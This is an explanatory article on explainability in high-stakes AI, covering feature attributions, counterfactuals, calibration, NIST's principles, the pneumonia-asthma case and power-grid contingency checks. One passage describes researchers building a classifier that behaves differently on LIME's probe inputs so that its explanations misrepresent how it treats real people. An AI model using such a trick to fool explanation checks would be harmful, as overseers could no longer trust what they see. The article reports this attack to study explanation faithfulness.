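# Why explainability matters for AI in critical infrastructure and high-stakes decisions

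## What explanations and confidence scores are, and what they are for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a certain output, or how the system behaves in general. It matters most where mistakes are serious or hard to undo, as in critical infrastructure (the power, water and transport systems a society depends on) and in decisions about a person's medical treatment, liberty, credit or welfare benefits. In most of these settings the AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision, so that person needs to be able to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one.

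The aim of explaining AI outputs is older than modern machine learning. Expert systems, the earlier programs built from hand-written rules, could explain an output by listing the rules behind it. This proved inadequate, according to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), and developers began to add arguments for particular decisions. A machine-learning model that fits millions of parameters to data has no such rules to list. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, called for work on systems that people could understand and trust, and the abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, has since spread widely, according to *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026).

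Researchers have never settled on definitions of "interpretability" and "explanation". Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers used "interpretability" as a technical term without agreeing on its meaning. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats "explanation" as an umbrella term whose meaning depends on what someone needs to know. Here, an explanation is an account of what led a model to a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to an output to indicate how likely the output is to be correct.

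### One score, two refusals

Suppose a lender uses a small statistical model to predict which applicants will fail to repay. The model has two inputs: D, the applicant's debt as a percentage of income, and M, the number of payments the applicant has missed. It combines them as

z = −2 + 0.04D + 0.6M

where z is the log-odds of default, that is, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. When z is 0 the two outcomes are equally likely, and the lender refuses every applicant whose z is above 0.

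Ana has a debt ratio of 45% and one missed payment, so her z is −2 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 0.4. Ben has a debt ratio of 60% and no missed payments, so his z is also −2 + 2.4 + 0 = 0.4. Both have a default probability of about 0.60, and the lender refuses both. A letter that gave only this probability would be identical for both applicants.

Researchers call a model like this interpretable because its structure is simple enough for a person to see how it reaches an output. Each extra percentage point of debt adds 0.04, and one missed payment weighs as much as 15 points of debt. This is a global explanation because it holds for every applicant. An explanation of why the lender refused Ana in particular is local. Interpretability also depends on the model's size. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can take in a linear formula with hundreds or thousands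 of inputs, even when every weight is visible.

Many models are too large or too tangled to read in this way. For those, developers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the opaque model has given its output. Often the method only feeds the model chosen inputs and records the outputs. People disagree about whether to use opaque models for high-stakes decisions at all. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the common view that readable models are less accurate, and that she would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless somebody can show that no interpretable model does as well.

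### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for the output. LIME, a widely used method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the case in question and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a linear one with few inputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the opaque model, π measures closeness to the case, L is the mismatch between f and g near the case, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in g are the explanation. They hold only near this case, and if f is highly nonlinear even there, a linear g may not fit it.

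Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its members. The calculation starts from the model's average output, before any fact about the applicant comes in. It then brings in the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the output. The size of that move can depend on the order, so the calculation runs through every possible order and takes the average. With two inputs, if v stands for the expected output given the inputs so far on view, the share of debt is

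φ(D) = ½ [v(D) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(D, M) − v(M)]

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that present a model's output as a sum of contributions from its inputs, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the actual output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input counts for more.

For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, each input's contribution is simply weight × (value − average value), which can be calculated by hand. Suppose the lender's average applicant has D = 30 and M = 0.5, which gives a z of −0.5. Ana and Ben both have a z 0.9 higher than that, for different reasons.

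| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio D | 45 | 60 |
| Missed payments M | 1 | 0 |
| Log-odds z (default probability) | 0.4 (0.60) | 0.4 (0.60) |
| Credit to debt | 0.04 × 15 = +0.6 | 0.04 × 30 = +1.2 |
| Credit to missed payments | 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.3 | 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 |
| Approval by lower debt alone | ratio of 35 | ratio of 50 |
| Approval by fewer missed payments alone | none instead of one | impossible |

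Ben's clean payment record counts in his favour and his debt outweighs it. Ana has a moderate problem on both counts. (The contributions add up in log-odds. They are not percentage points of probability, and a letter that presented them as such would be wrong.)

The main reason given for Ana's refusal depends on whom she is compared with, which so far has been the average applicant. If she is compared instead with somebody who only just got a loan, with D = 45, M = 0 and a z of −0.2, her debt contributes nothing and the missed payment contributes the full +0.6. The main reason has switched from debt to the missed payment, though neither Ana nor the model has changed. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another, finds that people ask why one thing happened instead of another,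 and that a good answer depends on the alternative they have in mind. An attribution always depends on such an alternative, and Ana has to guess what it is if the lender doesn't state it.

### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The Oxford Internet Institute summarises it as the minimum conditions for another decision, such as approval of a bank loan, which can be given without setting out the algorithm's full logic.

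Ana would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 35%, or with no missed payment. Ben has no missed payments to remove, so he would have needed a debt ratio of 50%, which is still higher than Ana's current ratio. Ana's case also shows why an attribution is a poor guide to action. An attribution that compares her with the average applicant assigns twice as much influence to her debt as to her missed payment, yet removing the missed payment alone would have got her the loan.

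Counterfactuals can also mislead because inputs in the real world change together. Suppose Ana puts all her money toward her debts and lowers her ratio to 35%, but misses another payment in the process. Her z is then −2 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 0.6, which is worse than when she started. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how Karimi and colleagues address this problem. They use a causal model, a map of which inputs affect which others, to find the smallest intervention that changes the output. The lender needs such a map before it can offer the advice honestly, and a model that only predicts default does not supply one.

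Anyone can check an attribution or a counterfactual for the loan formula against the formula itself. Nobody can do this with an opaque model, which raises the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model relied on. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision, because an explanation can be true or false whether or not the decision is correct. They describe an attack on LIME, a method that probes a model with artificial copies of real cases. Researchers built a classifier that behaved one way on real cases and another way on cases that looked like LIME's copies, so the explanations misrepresented how it treated real people. The same review finds that people's accounts of their own judgements are also largely unreliable.

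### What the 0.60 means

A confidence score is only as useful as its calibration, the property that outputs given a confidence of s are correct in a share s of cases:

P(correct | score = s) = s

The loan model's output is a prediction of default. If the model is calibrated, about 60 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.60 would default. Calibrated scores can affect how far people trust a particular output, but a model that gave every applicant the lender's overall default rate would be perfectly calibrated and still useless for choosing among them. Calibration is also an average. Suppose half of the people who score 0.60 resemble Ana and default at a rate of 50%, while the other half resemble Ben and default at 70%. The model is still calibrated at that score, even though 0.60 is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The lender would have trouble finding this out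 because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The score of 0.60 is the predicted probability that Ana will default, not the probability that refusing her is correct. The right threshold for refusal depends partly on money. If a repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default costs it 900, lending is profitable on average only when the default probability is below 0.10. A threshold of 0.50 makes sense only when the gain and the loss are equal. Whether refusal is correct also depends on whether the inputs are true and whether the lender is allowed to use them. If the missed payment on Ana's file is a clerical error, her real z is −0.2 and she should have had the loan, however well calibrated the model is across thousands of other people. Telling her about the missed payment lets her produce the bank statement to show the error, which she wouldn't know to do from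 the score alone.

Miller, drawing on psychology, similarly argues that probabilities matter to whether an explanation is true, but that citing them is less effective than citing causes. He says a statistical generalisation leaves people dissatisfied unless they are also told what causes the generalisation to hold.

### When an explanation is needed, and by whom

Many systems operate without explaining their outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of advertisement servers, postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They consider explanation unnecessary when a bad output has little consequence, or when long study and real use have given people grounds to trust the system despite its imperfections. They attribute the need for explanation to incompleteness, which means that nobody can fully specify what the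 system should achieve, and so nobody can fully optimise or test for it.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as they do for the position of a missile. Ana's 0.60 is uncertainty of this kind. The lender cannot put a number on its aims besides repayment, such as treating applicants fairly or not pushing a family into debts it cannot afford. The model has learned only to predict default, and better calibration would not make it account for those other aims. Doshi-Velez and Kim also note that an engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and that a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. In such cases, an explanation can help someone notice what was left out.

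The argument is good, but people sometimes read too much into it. It establishes a need for explanations but leaves open whether a given explanation meets that need. It also no longer applies when someone can state the missing goal precisely, because the system can then be tested directly against that goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this, and observe that research on privacy and some kinds of fairness has flourished with formal definitions and no explanations. For the remaining cases they ask for experiments, ideally with real users on the real task, and with explanations written by humans as a baseline.

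People want explanations of high-stakes systems for four purposes, which differ by who is asking. The operator, meaning the loan officer, the clinician or the engineer in the control room, mostly needs warranted trust, to decide whether to act on an output now. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. Someone can distrust a system and still have to use it. Appropriate reliance is accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while overreliance is accepting it when it is wrong. Most decision support is meant to achieve complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and an explanation that only makes the operator feel more confident doesn't help with that. An operator at a bedside or in a running plant also has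 only seconds or minutes to read an explanation, whereas a scientist might have days.

Developers use explanations for refinement, which means finding and fixing errors in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the held-out test messages. LIME's explanation for one message attributed much of the prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection and would have failed on messages from elsewhere. Measuring accuracy on messages from that collection could not have revealed the problem, because the test messages shared the quirk.

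Constraint checking tests whether an output respects limits that apply however good the prediction is. The operator needs it when making the decision, and the auditor needs it afterwards. For example, a rule might forbid loans above a debt ratio of 45%. An applicant with D = 48 and no missed payments has a z of −0.08, so the model approves the loan. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it doesn't include the cap. Ben's counterfactual is wrong for the same reason, since a ratio of 50% would satisfy the model but break the rule. One line of code could enforce this cap without an explanation. Explanations become useful for limits that are harder to write as a test, or that nobody thought to test.

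Fairness concerns both the auditor and the person affected, but they need different information. A fairness audit tests whether a system's errors or outcomes differ between groups in ways that matter, which requires records of many cases. Ana's attribution cannot show whether the lender wrongly refuses more women than men. Once an audit has found such a difference, a global explanation can help trace it to an input. The person affected wants to know about one decision, and in some cases has a legal right to reasons. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists three questions people in that position ask: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and whether a given factor was decisive in some other case. Attributions address the first question and counterfactuals the second. Ana can answer the third only if someone shows her Ben's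 file.

### NIST's four principles

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report by Phillips and colleagues on what an AI system's explanations should be like. The report allows that not all AI systems need explanations, and proposes four principles for those that do.

The principle that Phillips and colleagues call Explanation requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons, of any quality, for its outputs or workings. Their Meaningful principle requires that the intended recipient understand what the system supplies. Explanation Accuracy, their name for faithfulness, requires that the explanation reflect how the system really produced the output. The last two principles can conflict, because a lay reader may not understand a full explanation and a shorter one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues allow for this, and would judge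 a note to a borrower and a file for an engineer by different measures.

Knowledge Limits, the remaining principle, requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. For example, a program that identifies birds should report that it finds no bird in a photograph of an apple. If a photograph of a bird is too blurred to identify the species, the program should report that too.

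The loan formula fails this principle. An applicant with debts of 300% of income gets a z of 10 and a default probability above 0.9999, even if the lender has never seen a borrower with a ratio above 80%. The formula produces its most extreme probabilities where it has no data. An applicant who has never borrowed gets M = 0, the same value as someone who has paid on time for twenty years. Neither the probability nor the attribution would warn the loan officer of these problems. Knowledge limits may be the most important principle in a control room, where the dangerous situations are the rare ones, yet Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to build them into a system or test for them.

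### Explanation and justification

Ana may understand all of this and still object, asking why a ratio of 45% and one missed payment should be enough to turn someone away. Explaining the formula again would not answer her, because she is asking for a justification. A justification gives reasons, which others can check and contest, to show that a decision is right under a stated rule or standard. In Miller's terms, it concerns why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

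Tajouri and colleagues build their framework on this difference, also using a loan as the example. "Your income is below the threshold" explains a refusal, but not who set the threshold or why. A justification would include the lender's credit policy, the harm it is meant to prevent and the options open to people near the threshold, so that a reasonable applicant could accept the reasons while disliking the result.

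France assigns school-leavers to university courses through Parcoursup, a national platform built on a well-studied matching algorithm. About 23,000 applicants a year lodge formal appeals. The help available to them focuses on how the algorithm works, and the ministry can also point out that the system complies with the law. Rejected applicants mostly dispute neither point. They believe that a good student deserves a place on the course they choose, and explaining the algorithm or its legality does not address that belief.

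Several writers conclude that justification deserves more attention than it gets. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fairness, trustworthiness and the ability to contest a decision all depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that people affected by a decision need its rationale, as well as a view of the system, to contest it. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which helps people understand, from contestability, which lets them contest a decision and requires some channel for challenge and appeal. Ana, for example, needs someone at the lender to look at her bank statement.

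Researchers disagree over what makes a justification succeed. Hénin and Le Métayer, whose work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, tie it to an outside norm such as a law or an ethical rule. Tajouri and colleagues drop that requirement and consider whether argument can bring the recipient to agree. The outside norm seems the safer test for high-stakes decisions, because a skilful speaker can win agreement for bad reasons, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* had already warned that justifications can slide into persuasion. Tajouri and colleagues recognise this danger themselves, and imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby people to support the local economy, which sounds decent but may be a cover for excluding the poor. Someone who knows from a faithful explanation that the address decided the matter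 can test the stated reason, for instance by checking whether the software also rejects people from a poorer district closer to the office.

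## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks, but that the team decided against using them on patients.

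The reason came from a less accurate model that learned if-then rules. Under one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the hospital records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

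The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule too, because they learned from the same records, but nobody found the rule inside a network. The team could have fixed this problem, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients, but it worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the team chose logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the lender's loan model. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

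This caution meant choosing a less accurate model. Medical researchers often measure a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. Hospitals that rely on a model that ranks patients less well will also send home some people who should have stayed. The networks were never tested in a clinical trial, so nobody knows which choice would have harmed fewer patients.

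### Why the test score could not show the problem

Developers usually test a model on patient records that were not used to train it. In the pneumonia data, the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care and survived at the same high rate. Rating them as low risk therefore improved the model's score, and correcting the rule would, if anything, have lowered it.

The trouble is that the records and the decision involve different probabilities:

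in the records: P(death | patient, care the patient received)

for the decision: P(death | patient, sent home)

A model can perfectly predict how patients fare under their usual care, and be perfectly calibrated, while being badly wrong about how they would fare without it. More records of patients who received that care don't help. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined would have failed on messages from elsewhere, but the asthma rule would probably have passed a test at any hospital that sent asthma patients to intensive care. Testing the rule directly would mean sending some of those patients home and counting the deaths. Caruana (2017) later described to an audience an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with a test AUC of 0.95. He said it would not be safe to use until a human expert had understood and edited it.

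### Reading and editing a generalized additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later with a more flexible kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and 46 inputs such as age, temperature and blood tests. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Their version, called a GA2M, also includes some pairs of inputs:

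g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death and g converts it to log-odds. β₀ is the starting value for an average patient, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for a pair of inputs. The loan formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training program fits the single curves first, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for, and keeps the best. For pneumonia it kept 10 pairs out of 1,035, so the whole model is 56 graphs.

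Each curve plots a patient's value on the horizontal axis against the points it adds to the log-odds. An average patient starts at about −2.2, a risk of roughly 10%. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If everything else contributes nothing, a 40-year-old has a log-odds of −2.47, a risk of about 8%, and an 86-year-old has −1.85, about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the older patient's risk to at least 30%. The pairs cover cases where the effect of one input depends on another. For instance, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest adults, whereas risk rises with age in patients without cancer.

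The new model also learned the asthma pattern, and its graph for asthma showed lower risk for patients who had it. An expert can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it doesn't shift the model's average prediction, because each graph averages zero across the training patients. To redraw it, the expert has to decide how dangerous untreated asthma is, which the records cannot show.

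Other graphs also looked wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed both patterns despite having readable models, so a readable model makes such errors possible to find but does not guarantee that anyone will. The heart-rate graph showed a problem with the data. The hospitals had entered zero for any value that was normal or unmeasured, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The predicted risk also fell after age 100, where there were very few patients, and Caruana (2022) describes repairing the curve by forcing it never to fall.

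Even a readable curve shows only a correlation. Risk jumps at about age 67, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement and a change of insurance explain it, but they cannot rule out chance. The curves also depend on which inputs the model uses. If a developer dropped asthma and retrained the model, related inputs could pick up part of its effect, and the same error would be harder to see.

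The readable models lost little or no accuracy, as these AUCs from Caruana and colleagues show. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost (small trees, added in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
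| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

This comparison does not include the 1990s neural network. That network had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same patients, which would put it close to the GA2M.

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody will inspect every graph. Caruana and colleagues instead showed the terms that contributed most to one patient's risk, which helps with that patient but is a poor way to find an error nobody suspects. Even a small model can be hard to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair graphs in such models are often so jagged that a practitioner cannot compare them with what experts know. Koike restricts each pair graph to a simple smooth bump and reports that accuracy on six benchmarks was similar to that of standard GAMs and approached that of GA2Ms. Readable models of this family have also spread beyond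 medicine, including to a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam.

### Rudin's argument, and how far it holds

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against opaque models mainly because post-hoc explanations of them must be unfaithful to the model in some cases. A simple explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If the explanations are right 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which 10% to ignore.

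This argument works well against methods such as LIME, which put a simpler model in place of the original. It works less well against counterfactuals, because anyone with access to an opaque model can change one input, run it again and accurately report the result. Rudin answers that a true statement may still leave out too much. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that a model used, can look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so it shows which parts the model used but not how it used them. She adds that people often need to combine a prediction with facts outside the database, which is difficult when they cannot see what the prediction already includes.

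Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning. In her work on electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. She also reports that interpretable models did just as well in a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked for an opaque model plus an explanation. She hypothesizes that this happens because limited data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which statisticians call a Rashomon set, and a large set is likely to include an interpretable one. However, two interpretable models from the same set may provide different reasons for the same prediction about a patient.

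Later comparisons support her claim on many tables of data and contradict it on some. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tables by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one table, boosted trees scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. On another, boosted trees scored 0.638, a single decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be readable, scored 0.634 on that second table, although its developers ran the comparison. A handful of tables can't settle the matter. Billa et al. (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on a large public collection in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*,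 and they say that guidance on how such models compare is still limited.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition. Her alternative is a network that compares parts of a new image with stored examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see which two patches it matched without knowing why it rated them as similar. Some text models select a few words to serve as the explanation and base the prediction on those words alone. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) found that this design can create false correlations even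 when the training data contain none.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well, or at least require companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. The second proposal seems easier to defend because it requires a comparison between the two kinds of model without assuming the result.

### When explanations disagree

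Developers who keep an opaque model often run several attribution methods on it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled an explanation that treated a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan and another explanation that treated it as a reason not to refuse.

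Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on Shapley values, on four datasets. For a model that sorted news by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of a picture almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

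The researchers also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants based their choice on a method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third on which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. The sample is small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying given the pneumonia case. A developer who saw one explanation in which asthma lowered the predicted risk and another in which it didn't matter would probably have dismissed the first, even though it described the model correctly.

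Some of the disagreement is harmless because attribution methods make different comparisons, just as the main reason Ana was refused changed with the person she was compared to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods measure the same quantity from the same starting point, which they often don't. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can have every property people would like.

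Matching the methods doesn't remove all the instability. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept the same type of classifier but changed age from an exact number to a set of ranges. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, yet between 45% and 94% had a large change in SHAP's attribution to age while their prediction stayed the same. The overall ranking of inputs hardly changed. A developer can therefore rely more on SHAP's overall ranking of a model's inputs than on its explanation of one applicant's result.

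### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

Rudin mentions a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", a label on the image that described the X-ray machine. She thought even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested that kind of claim by deliberately introducing such faults.

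Researchers added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children in one age group, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to that group more than 85% of the time. When an image contained the tag, heat maps from the faulty model highlighted it. But heat maps from sound models that ignored the tag also tended to highlight it, so an engineer could mistake a sound model for a faulty one. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The blur mostly went undetected, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

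An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues found no conclusive sign of the fault in those images. Three of the four heat-map methods did produce maps that were, on their scale, only weakly similar to a sound model's. But an engineer has no sound model to compare with, and a difference wouldn't tell her what was wrong.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned only some participants about possible false signals. The median answers were:

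| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had no warning did not reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw, though heat maps and concept scores made them somewhat more doubtful. The only group that rejected it had been warned and saw concept scores, which test a concept that somebody has already named. The participants were judging dogs, and many had little experience with machine learning, so the result may not carry over to specialists. Other researchers have tested clinicians with heat maps from biased models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanation methods on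 unknown signals and concluded that some may work, but a person can still miss the information that a method provides.

Work from 2025 and 2026 fits this division between known and unknown faults. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings used to train an emotion classifier, and one explanation method located them with an AUC of 0.92. The researchers knew to look for coughs, and a model trained on the clean recordings also gave the cough some weight.

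Other researchers have tried to automate the search for patterns that could mislead a model. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. Each comes with a short program that detects the pattern, so later tests can check whether the classifier depends on it. For images, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces which concepts a network associates with each class. It automatically found that one network associated graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds.

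*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts often have to inspect unusual model behaviour by hand to decide whether it is an error, because it can be clinically valid but rare. Under the checklist for surgical AI in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), developers should flag inputs that could not plausibly cause the outcome but accompany it because of how a hospital works. This check would catch a hospital tag, but it might miss asthma, which is a plausible influence on pneumonia deaths. The model's mistake was to treat asthma as lowering the risk of death instead of raising it.

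## Power-grid advice and the limits it must respect

Nobody could test the asthma rule directly without sending sick people home, but power-grid operators can try an action on a computer model of the network before carrying it out. This makes the grid a good case for examining constraint checking. If software can already test a proposed action against the network's limits, it isn't obvious what an explanation adds.

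Grid operators in control rooms keep generation equal to demand, hold voltage and frequency within limits, and respond when equipment fails. One of their main worries is congestion, when a line carries more power than it safely can. Current heats a line, so every line has a thermal limit. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. This cascade can end in a blackout.

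Operators therefore prepare for failures before they happen. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N elements must stay within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers test this with contingency analysis, in which software simulates the loss of each element in turn, calculates the new power flows, and lists the limits they would break.

### Two lines and a repair crew

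Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, are the only route from a group of power stations to a city. Each is rated at 100 MW. A carries 70 MW and B carries 50 MW, so neither is near its limit. But if either line trips (disconnects automatically), the other must carry all 120 MW, 20% above its rating. The grid therefore already breaks the N-1 rule, even though the city has power and no alarm is sounding.

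An AI assistant proposes closing the switches on a third line, C, which also has a rating of 100 MW and currently carries nothing. Power divides among parallel lines according to their electrical properties. If it divides among A, B and C in the ratio 7:5:8, the flows in megawatts are:

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with C open | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| C closed | 42 | 30 | 48 |
| C closed, then A trips | 0 | 46 | 74 |
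| C closed, then B trips | 56 | 0 | 64 |
| C closed, then C trips | 70 | 50 | 0 |

No line carries more than 74 MW, so the remedy passes. A full power-flow simulation runs the same check on the whole network and also calculates voltages. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists the limits that AI outputs must respect in a power system, including voltage limits, thermal ratings and generator constraints. Once somebody has written such a limit as a number, software can test any proposal against it, as with the lender's cap on debt. The table would be the same whether the proposal came from a vast neural network or a random guess.

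Suppose line C carries nothing because a repair crew is working on it, but the network model records only that the switches are open. A simulation of closing the switches would still pass, even though closing them could kill someone. Utilities schedule maintenance, and a developer can add the schedule to the model so that the software checks for crews as another limit. The danger remains when nobody has entered the relevant information, such as that a job has overrun. Experienced operators often know such things, but Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that this kind of knowledge is hard to express mathematically or capture in a machine-learning model.

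Most explanations would not help here. A feature attribution might accurately show that the AI proposed closing C because of the load on A. A counterfactual might show that it would have proposed nothing if the two lines had been carrying 100 MW between them, but neither explanation would include the crew. A list of assumptions would be more useful, because an operator who read "this plan assumes that line C is ready for service" might remember the crew. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* makes the similar point that operators need to understand the assumptions behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation. But a developer who thinks of listing that assumption could often have the software check it instead. The list is most valuable where the developer knows that something matters but has no reliable data on it.

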